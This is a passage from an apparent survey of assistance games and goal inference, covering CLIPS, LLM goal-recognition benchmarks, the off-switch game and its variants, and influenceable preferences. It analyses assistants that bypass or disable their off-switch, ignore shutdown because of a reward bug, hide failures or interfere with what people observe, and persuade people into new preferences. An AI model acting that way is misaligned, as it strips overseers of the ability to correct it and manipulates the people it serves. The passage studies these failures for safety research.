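The options matter because they determine what the person could have done instead. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The formula captures this because a different instruction would have had a higher reward for such a person. Linguists call interpreting an instruction in light of its alternatives *pragmatic* interpretation, as opposed to literal interpretation.

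If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward function, the assistant multiplies their likelihoods. In the corridor, a remark that is seven times as likely from someone who wants room 1 has the same effect on the assistant's belief as a second step left. Words can also reveal preferences that apply beyond the current request. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), the assistant books a flight after each request and updates its belief about how much the user cares about features such as price and carrier, so that it can later choose among new flights without instructions.

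The person never states the set of options, though, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about it can lead to wrong inferences. For example, an assistant that assumes the person can reach the off switch will take their inaction as approval even when they can't reach it.

### CLIPS: combining actions with instructions

CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), the system in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, applies this idea to people who act and speak. Its human model has four steps:

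1. The person has a goal and works out a plan for both themselves and the assistant.
2. They follow their part of the plan with Boltzmann noise, and expect the assistant to follow its part.
3. At each step, they may decide to speak. If so, they pick a few notable actions from the next stretch of the plan, such as handing over a key.
4. They put these actions into words. A language model supplies the probability of the exact wording, given the chosen actions.

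To infer the goal, CLIPS runs this model for every possible goal and a range of β values. It multiplies the weight of each combination by the probability of the person's action. If the person spoke, it also multiplies by the probability of the words, summed over all the sets of actions the person could have been describing. It then chooses an action with the Q_MDP shortcut.

The update leaves out the assistant's own actions, even though the person's plan includes them. Otherwise, an assistant that had been standing still could take that as evidence that the person's goal needs no help.

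The tests used 30 puzzles in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems, and 25 tasks in a simulated household. In one puzzle, the player asks for a red key when there are three, and CLIPS infers from the player's movements which one is useful. In another, the player asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. In one household task, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives" without saying how many.

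On the puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. Using only the instruction lowered this to 0.55, and using only the actions lowered it to 0.31. The household figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. A perfect score was impossible because the evidence sometimes fitted several goals equally well. Assistants that used only one kind of evidence or took instructions literally needed plans 1.26 to 1.68 times as long. A hundred people judged the puzzles, and their average ratings of the likely goals had a correlation of 0.93 with those of CLIPS.

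GPT-4V, an early language model that could process images, scored only 0.29 on the puzzles, but it saw just the final frame of the animation that people watched. The problems were also small and hand-made, and the experimenters used a program in place of a person when they measured how much the help saved. CLIPS checks each goal individually, which would not work with a very large number of goals.

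### When the true goal is missing

Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other. If none of them is right, their probabilities still add up to 1, and the one that best fits the evidence can end up looking almost certain.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of someone who pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot has no hypothesis about distance from the table, so it may take the push as evidence for some other preference. Their remedy is to treat β as unknown too and update a joint belief:

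b′(θ, β) ∝ P(action | θ, β) · b(θ, β).

If some θ explains the person's behaviour well, high values of β become more probable. If none does, low values become more probable, and at low β the person's actions carry little information about θ. The assistant then becomes less confident in all its hypotheses instead of settling on one.

Suppose the person in the corridor wants none of the rooms and is pacing during a phone call. They step left, left, right and left. An assistant with β fixed at 10 gives room 1 a probability of 0.94 and opens the left door. Another assistant starts by giving a probability of 0.5 to the person's steps being random (β = 0). After the same four steps, it gives a probability of 0.74 to the steps being random and 0.43 to room 1, so it asks the person instead of opening a door.

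This works because pacing doesn't look like heading for any room. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that someone can want something outside the list and still behave in a way that a listed goal explains fairly well. If the person is heading for a window at the left end of the corridor, each step fits room 1. After six steps, even the assistant that allows for random steps gives room 1 a probability of 0.91. More varied evidence might expose the error, but a larger list of goals makes it harder to spot, because more behaviour fits something on the list. The experiments by Bobu and colleagues, with demonstrations and physical corrections of a robot arm, used only a few dimensions of preference.

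### When the human model is wrong

The inference can fail even when the true goal is on the list. Suppose the person's first step left was random. The correct probability for room 1 is still 0.25, so OPEN ONE should score 0.25 and OPEN THREE 0.75. The assistant assumed the step was purposeful and calculated 0.7 and 0.3, so it wrongly prefers OPEN ONE.

Further evidence corrects for a person's occasional slips but not for their habits. If the person always turns left in corridors, the inferred probability that they want room 1 goes from 0.7 to 0.94 to 0.99 over three steps, whichever room they actually want. The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as independent noise, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that many human mistakes are systematic. People put things off, forget, and dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person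 might infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

One response is to learn the person's biases along with their goals. Evans and colleagues did this in 2015 for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, but their method requires knowing in advance which biases to look for.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without such assumptions the problem has no unique solution. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. The assistant already knows π perfectly, so watching for longer can't help.

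Any reward function R is compatible with π, because a planner p that outputs π regardless of the reward satisfies p(R) = π. In the corridor, someone who always steps left might want room 1 and plan well, want to avoid room 1 and plan terribly, or want nothing and simply step left. All three explanations predict every step equally well. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under one of these reward functions will be at least half the worst possible loss.

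Older work on inverse reinforcement learning had already found that behaviour doesn't determine the reward function. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Some of it disappears if the assistant sees the person act optimally in enough different environments. But the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe can remain however many environments the assistant observes, because the planner may be irrational in all of them.

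Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones. The paper measures simplicity as the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and argues that this doesn't help either:

1. Any compatible pair produces π when the planner is applied to the reward function. So a program for the pair becomes a program for π with a short addition, and no pair can be much simpler than π itself.
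2. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as π. One combines zero reward with the planner that always outputs π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and has a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, so the person never makes a mistake.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. A sensible account of someone is therefore about as simple as one in which they want exactly the opposite.

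These steps assume a programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. The further claim that sensible pairs are considerably more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture. The paper supports it by describing the detail a sensible account would need, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Step 3 doesn't depend on the conjecture, and confusing a goal with its opposite is already a serious error.

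One possible reply is that many apparent biases are sensible uses of limited time and memory, so a theory of efficient thinking could supply the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely hard in practice. They add that a version based on the environments in which people evolved would confuse people's goals with what evolution selected for.

The assistant can ask the person what they want, but the answer is also behaviour, and to learn from it the assistant must assume that people usually know what they want and say so. This assumption is quite reasonable, although people's accounts of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

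The best reply to the theorem is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they can't have derived from behaviour alone. The Boltzmann model with a positive β is one such assumption, since it rules out the planner that always picks the worst action. The theorem is therefore compatible with CLIPS and similar systems, but their designers have to justify the human model by something other than its fit to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention an attempt to start with a roughly rational planner and let it adapt to someone's systematic errors.

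### How well language models infer goals

Language models learn from text in which people often explain each other's behaviour, so they may pick up some of these shared assumptions. Recent tests measure how well the models combine the assumptions with evidence.

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave four models some of the actions from a plan, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and asked them to assign a probability to each candidate goal. There were about 14 candidates on average. An answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest score or tied for it. The paper compares the models with an older method that counts *landmarks*, actions that every plan for a given goal must include.

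| Method | Correct with 10% of actions | With 50% | With all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with 10% of it, so it was probably relying on its prior. Qwen often returned no answer. GPT-OSS's lead at 10% is partly an effect of the scoring, since it named almost five goals on average, while the landmark method named 1.3.

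The prompt also required the scores before any written explanation. Gusmão and colleagues intended this as a control, but GPT-OSS generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200. GPT-OSS probably reasoned much more before giving its scores, so the table may reflect how much each model reasoned more than how capable it is.

Inferring a goal is harder for models when they have no list to choose from. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave open-weight models part of a person's goal and a plan the person believed would achieve all of it. The plan didn't work because the person had false beliefs about the starting situation. Only two models completed most problems. The better one, Qwen3.5-27B, identified the complete goal in 12% to 52% of cases, depending on the type of problem. No model asked a question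 unless told to. When told to, they questioned another language model playing the person. Asking raised the other model's score on block-stacking problems from 13% to 42% (Gemma-4-26B), but Qwen's best score fell from 52% to 37%, and both models more often added goals the person didn't have. The simulated person's answers were sometimes false and sometimes simply listed the goals, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of good questions.

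Commercial assistants show a similar pattern in *π-Bench* (2026), which tests nine models on long tasks with unstated requirements. The models met 44% to 63% of these requirements without being told, and drew out another 8% to 12% with targeted questions. The simulated user had to volunteer the rest. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on needs that a user implies in conversation. The models were especially weak at offering something useful after finishing a task, and their scores on six standard benchmarks predicted this ability poorly.

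A model's final answer may not reveal errors in how it updated its beliefs, so *BayesBench* (2026) tracks the beliefs of seven open-weight models turn by turn, for instance as they infer a user's taste in films. Larger models identified types of user more accurately, but on a simpler task with biased coins they sometimes became more confident than the evidence justified.

CLIPS avoids this problem by using the language model only for likelihoods and updating with Bayes' rule. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) extends this approach to actions, with the language model estimating how likely each action is under each hypothesis about someone's preferences. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), the language model supplies the prior, and Bayes' rule updates it as the user makes choices. This was never significantly worse than showing the choices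 to the language model and having it predict the next one. On four of seven datasets, the language model alone fell further behind as choices accumulated, by up to 17 percentage points. The quality of the prior mattered less, and on three datasets an assistant with an uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice.

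## Asking, waiting and deferring when the goal is uncertain

After the person's first step left in the corridor, the assistant gives room 1 a probability of 0.7, so opening a door immediately has an expected reward of at most 0.7. An assistant that knew the room would always open the right door and get a reward of 1. The answer therefore adds 0.3, and asking is better than opening a door immediately if the penalty for asking is less than that. ASK has a penalty of 0.2, so its expected reward is 0.8.

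Decision theorists call the 0.3 the *value of information*. In general it is

E_o[ max_a E(R | a, o) ] − max_a E(R | a),

which is the expected reward from choosing after seeing an observation o, minus the expected reward from choosing now. It is never negative, because an assistant that learns something useless can still do what it would have done anyway.

People don't always answer correctly, though. Suppose the assistant asks "Do you want room 1?" and the answer is right with probability q. If q is above 0.7, the assistant does best to act on the answer, so it opens the right door with probability q. With a penalty of 0.2 for asking, the question beats opening a door at once only if q is above 0.9. If q is between 0.5 and 0.7, room 1 is still more likely than not after a "no", so the answer can't change what the assistant does, and asking doesn't help even without the penalty.

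The assistant can also wait and watch. If the person takes another step, the assistant will open the right door with probability 0.875. Watching is therefore better than asking at once if there is no penalty for the delay, but a penalty of 0.1 makes asking at once better.

When Sikes and Sreedharan told language models to ask questions, one model became worse at inferring goals. False answers may be part of the reason, because a model that treats every answer as true can infer a goal less accurately than if it had not asked.

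### The off-switch game

Asking for permission differs from asking other questions because the person's answer can stop the assistant. An assistant with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when uncertainty about the goal gives the assistant a reason not to disable its off switch.

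The assistant is considering one action, worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it. It can:

- act at once and bypass the off-switch, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce the action and wait, after which the person either lets it go ahead (U) or switches it off (0).

Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. The assistant's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

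Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0).

A faultless person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so the assistant never loses by waiting. It strictly gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. The person's decision reveals the sign of U, and Δ is the value of that information.

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

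Waiting helps only if the person's choice depends on U. If the person tossed a coin to decide whether to allow the action, waiting would be worth 0.1, halfway between the values of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch used this way to a lightning strike, from which the assistant learns nothing about whether the action was a good idea.

### When the person makes mistakes

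If the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − ε) − 0.4ε = 0.6 − ε. This is more than 0.2 only when ε is below 0.4. If taking up the person's attention also lowers the value of waiting by c, then ε + c has to be below 0.4.

The 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. In general, if the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, then acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − ε. The assistant defers when ε is less than 1 − p, that is, when the person is less likely to make a mistake than the action is to be bad. An assistant that is 99% sure will not wait for someone who errs 2% of the time, and one that is completely sure will wait only for someone who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates preferences from what the person communicates.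 If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain.

A fixed error rate is a crude model, since people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a Boltzmann-rational person, who lets the action go ahead with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). When the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

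Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is large when the assistant is very uncertain and the person's choice closely tracks U. The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

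Making an assistant less certain than its evidence warrants can make it defer more, but it also makes the assistant less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the assistant had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too uncertain keeps waiting for approval and gets little done.

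### What obedience costs

An assistant that always defers also carries out the person's mistaken orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. They define *obedience* as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the *autonomy advantage* as the expected reward it earns beyond what following the order would have earned. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. A robot that infers the person's preferences θ from the orders and acts on its average estimate has an advantage of at least zero if its model is correct. This robot obeys every order only if the person never errs.

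In simulations with ten actions and ten reward features, the robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed only the best orders. People who made more mistakes eventually gained more from the robot's disobedience, but those gains took longer to appear because their orders were noisier evidence about θ.

A wrong model can reverse this advantage. When its model left out features that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient and still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

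They also find a reason not to use the theoretically optimal robot. A wrong β can change which action it chooses, because β determines how much weight it gives to the orders relative to its prior. A *maximum likelihood* robot ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes the orders most probable. If it has the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational person, its estimate of θ is off by a constant factor, but it still chooses the same action.

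The maximum likelihood robot also obeys the first order it receives whenever some θ would make that order the best one, so the designer can use this property to test the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen only that order. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations with missing features, this robot earned more reward than one without the test, and it did equally well when no features were missing.

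### When the assistant's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can remove an assistant's incentive to obey. The assistant chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, the assistant's reward function has a sign error, and it calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then expects 2 or 54 from the risky option. Both are more than 1, so although the person's orders may reveal θ, learning it would not change the assistant's choice.

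The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases. A loss of 50 in those cases lowers the expected reward by 2.5, which is more than the person's maximum gain of 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty assistant ignores it for the same reason. If the programmers instead hard-code the assistant to obey the command, the person can order the safe option and then shut the assistant down if it disobeys, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. But the faulty assistant will take a route on which the command is unavailable if there is one.

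This doesn't contradict the theorem about the off-switch game, which assumes that the assistant's beliefs follow correctly from the evidence. The test by Milli and colleagues should catch this error, because under the faulty function no θ makes the safe option best, so no θ could explain an order to take it. Carey replies to such remedies that a system protected against some errors can still ignore shutdown because of others. A shutdown button is meant for when every other safeguard has failed, so it should work even if the prior or reward function is wrong.

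A prior can cause trouble even when there is no bug. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, one assistant's prior made it so sure of the wrong shape that the person could not correct it.

### After the assistant has learned all it can

An assistant in the off-switch game defers because it can learn about the person's goal from their decision. Once it has learned everything it can about that goal, it gains nothing more by deferring. This is the *problem of fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts a dispute in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised the problem as an objection to the approach of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The post gives the example of an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI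 isn't sure which colour that is, but this uncertainty gives it no reason to let anyone stop it from making paperclips.

The incentive to defer can disappear long before the assistant knows everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the off-switch is the only source of information about the objective. With another source, the assistant might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide by itself. Suppose in the example with +1 and −1 the person errs 10% of the time, and the assistant can investigate and reach a verdict that is wrong 5% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.5 and deciding alone 0.55. Checking with the person afterwards wouldn't help, because after either verdict the assistant is less likely to be wrong than the person.

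Defenders of the approach can reply that this assistant did nothing wrong by ceasing to defer, because it now makes fewer mistakes and the person is better off by 0.05. That is true if the 5% is accurate, but an assistant with a wrong human model may be just as confident and mistaken far more often. The objection is therefore essentially Carey's, and it is still serious because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that unlimited observation can't correct a wrong assumption about how someone's behaviour relates to their goals. Uncertainty therefore protects the person mainly while the assistant is still learning, and the person also needs an off-switch afterwards.

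*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference independent of uncertainty. The assistant gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off, and no reward for the task can outweigh this term. Terms with less weight reward a working off-switch, honesty and limited side effects (a later section covers side-effect penalties), and the task reward has the least weight. In a one-round game, this assistant always waits, however confident it is. If it has learned the terms with small errors, the probability of failure remains bounded.

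Always waiting doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that an assistant can obey shutdown and still do harm on average. It is guaranteed to be beneficial only if a person stops every action that looks worse than switching it off. The designer also has to implement the first term correctly, which is a much smaller job than modelling everything the person wants.

### When each side knows something the other does not

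The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, the assistant has code that would delete files for the person. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

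| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average reward of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The optimal plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern. The person follows the same rule, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So even with a shared reward and a perfectly rational person, the best assistant sometimes bypasses the off-switch.

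Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the person already observes, some optimal plan has the assistant always wait, and that if the person's observations add nothing to the assistant's, some optimal plan has it never wait. Both results hold even if neither side knows the full state of the world.

If one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the listener can make the decision. In the file example, an assistant that told the person the type of code could always wait. The person would then run the code only in the two cases where it works, for an average of 2. An assistant of Nayebi's kind would therefore lose nothing by waiting in this example if it also reported what it saw.

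Between these extremes, the effects are harder to predict. More information never lowers the reward of the best plan, but it can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the whole number, the best plan has the assistant run one type of code without asking. The average reward rises from 1 to 4/3 because the person's new information makes a better division of labour possible. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which allowing the assistant one extra message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

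Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that bypasses the switch only when this serves the person is still a concern, because a reward function may leave out part of what the person cares about. The plan with the highest reward therefore isn't always the one the person would prefer. Their results assume a single round and feedback that carries no penalty, and they leave open how often such games arise in practice.

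### When a helpful assistant hides information

An assistant with private information can also influence what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) give each player in the assistance game separate observations. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the person more information.

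An assistant that shares the person's reward often has a reason to be open about its failures. In one example, the assistant installs software on a machine where error logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the person should not run it, for a reward of 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the expected reward is 0.5, so the optimal assistant reveals its own failures. Earlier work had found that training on human feedback can reward a system for hiding error messages.

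Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant sometimes has to interfere to reach an optimal solution, but only when it has private information. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the person's other software. If the assistant can't tell the person, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list.

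Although this seems to conflict with the rule that information never has negative value, the two are consistent when the person knows the assistant's policy, because the shortened list then tells them which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution that avoids interference in this broader sense, which takes the whole policy into account. If the assistant can send unlimited free messages, it doesn't need to hide anything in the narrower sense either. The researchers doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

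The assistant may also interfere with what the person sees as a way of asking about their preferences. Suppose it will later choose a computer for the person and needs to know whether they prefer one with a graphics processor. The person is now choosing between two machines without graphics processors, so their choice only shows which brand they like. If the assistant makes one machine look as if it has a graphics processor, the choice reveals something about that preference. When the person always picks the option with the best immediate reward, this interference can be the assistant's best response. The assistant has no incentive to interfere in this way if the two can exchange messages freely, or if the person plays optimally and uses the choice of brand to signal whether they prefer a graphics processor, though Emmons and colleagues consider the second case implausible.

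The last incentive comes from the person's mistakes. In one example, a person chooses between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who reads the summary compares an expected 4 with 0 and earns 3.93 on average. If they read the manual instead, they earn 3.86 on average, because they choose the wrong setting about a quarter of the time when the better one is worth only 1. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual. This result depends heavily on the human model, because a person who always chose the better setting would earn an average of 4 with either document.

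## Preferences that change, conflict or can be influenced

An assistance game keeps θ fixed, but people's wishes change, and an assistant that talks to someone every day may be one of the causes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Watching her for longer won't help the assistant decide which request to follow, because it already knows what she wanted then and what she wants now.

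### A reward function that moves

Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to a *dynamic reward MDP* (DR-MDP), which consists of:

- a set of states S;
- a set Θ of reward parameters;
- a set A of actions for the assistant;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for every θ in Θ.

Here θ covers everything in the person's mind that affects how they evaluate events, including beliefs and moods. Because T depends on the assistant's action, the assistant can change θ. Each reward function also scores steps taken while the person has a different θ, just as a sober person has views about what their friends should let them do when drunk.

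Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant knows every reward function and how θ changes, so any remaining difficulty does not come from inference. If a single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the assistant should follow it. Otherwise, the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*, and the designer has to decide which reward function scores each step.

Suppose the person values X at 5 and Y at 3 (X could be room 1 in the corridor, and Y room 3). The assistant can deliver one of them, and it can first persuade the person to value X at 0 and Y at 10. If the score depends on what the person values when the assistant delivers, persuading them and delivering Y scores 10, while delivering X without persuading them scores 5. If the score depends on what they valued initially, X scores 5 and Y scores 3, so the assistant should deliver X.

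The person may also dislike the persuasion itself. Say the initial reward function scores it at −4 and the later one at 0. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which lead to these choices:

| Objective | Reward function that scores each step | Best plan here |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's current one | Persuade, then deliver Y (−4 + 10 = 6) |
| Final reward | The one they have at the end | Persuade, then deliver Y (10) |
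| Initial reward | The one they had at the start | Deliver X (5) |
| Natural shifts | The one they would have had by then if the assistant had done nothing | Deliver X (5) |
| Constrained real-time | The current one, but the assistant must not alter how θ develops | Deliver X (5) |
| Myopic | The current one, looking only one step ahead | Deliver X (5) |
| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | X or Y, depending on the designer |
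| ParetoUD | Every reachable one, separately | X or Y, without persuasion |

ParetoUD accepts a plan only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. It then discards any plan for which another acceptable plan scores higher under one reward function and no lower under the rest. Delivering X scores 5 under the initial reward function and 0 under the one that results from persuasion, while delivering Y scores 3 and 10, so ParetoUD keeps both. Persuading and then delivering Y scores 3 − 4 = −1 under the initial function, which is worse than doing nothing, so ParetoUD rejects it.

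Another advantage of ParetoUD is that, unlike real-time reward, it never compares the 5 with the 10. That comparison assumes that the person uses the same scale before and after persuasion. If persuasion only makes them give everything a higher number, the argument for persuading them fails.

### What the objectives permit in harder cases

Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant that can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob initially scores this at −100, but as a believer he scores it at +100. Real-time reward favours converting him if there are at least three steps, and final reward favours it even if there is only one. Initial reward looks sensible here because it favours leaving Bob alone, but it can do badly in other cases. If he starts out as a believer, it favours keeping him one, and if he drifts away from these beliefs, it favours converting him back.

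An assistant can also change someone's preferences when its objective doesn't account for such changes. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward encourages him to write and keeps him at it, however miserable he is. The natural-shifts and myopic objectives give the same result.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid these failures, mostly by having the AI do nothing. They leave Bob and Derek alone, but they also stop an AI personal trainer from nudging Diana off the couch, because she doesn't want nudges when she is tired, even though she is glad of them when she is energetic. Teaching and therapy work by changing people, so a complete ban on influence would rule out much of their value. ParetoUD allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, but a single objecting version blocks it.

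Another possible remedy is to limit how far ahead the assistant plans. Suppose the initial function scores persuasion at −50 and the assistant then delivers X or Y every day. Each Y scores 5 more than each X, so the gain makes up for the initial loss after ten days. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward after the change is higher than any the assistant could achieve without it, then making the change gives more real-time reward over a long enough period. A short horizon removes this incentive but leaves delayed harm out of the assistant's planning. For example, clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes readers trust the recommendations less, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

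Carroll and colleagues also doubt that any general objective could handle every case. Bob's case and Diana's have the same transitions and rewards, so an objective that uses only these must treat them alike, even though many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this argument depends on what the model leaves out. A richer model could record whether the assistant lied, for instance, or how people score changes in their own preferences, but somebody would still have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

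### Serving what the person would want if they knew more

A defender of preference-based definitions can reply that the assistant should serve the preferences the person would have if they were better informed and had thought for longer, rather than their initial or persuaded preferences. In the example, the right choice then depends on how the assistant would persuade them. If it would point out a true and relevant fact, such as that Y contains the piano they are looking for, then Y was the better choice from the start. If it would lie, the informed values are still 5 and 3, and it should deliver X. Both answers seem right, and the assistant gains nothing by lying. The approach also suits someone who is still discovering what they like, as in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*.

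But not every change in preferences comes from better information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people may take up an art form in order to come to appreciate it, or stop wanting things their circumstances prevent them from having. In these cases, neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed than the other, so informed preferences are only a partial solution.

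A more ambitious version, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, uses what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In a DR-MDP, these idealized preferences are a privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody could measure this reward. People can't enter the ideal state to report what they would want, and correcting their ordinary feedback would require separating their biases from their goals, which is impossible from behaviour alone.

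They also object that pursuing a privileged reward can push the person away from it, as happens to Derek. I find this less convincing, because an ideal reward function would already take Derek's unhappiness into account. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective for a DR-MDP can be rewritten as a single fixed reward function, provided that the state includes the whole history. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a correct fixed reward function, but it doesn't show how to find one, and the designer needs that function to choose between X and Y.

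A third option is to average over the person's different selves. If the initial self has weight w, delivering X scores 5w, while delivering Y without persuasion scores 3w + 10(1 − w). Y scores higher when w is below 5/6. The designer must justify the weight, put both selves' preferences on a common scale, and decide whether a self that exists only if the assistant creates it should count.

### Preferences with gaps

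Both selves in the example can rank X and Y, but people often can't rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would make the person prefer to move, but here the person may still have no preference.

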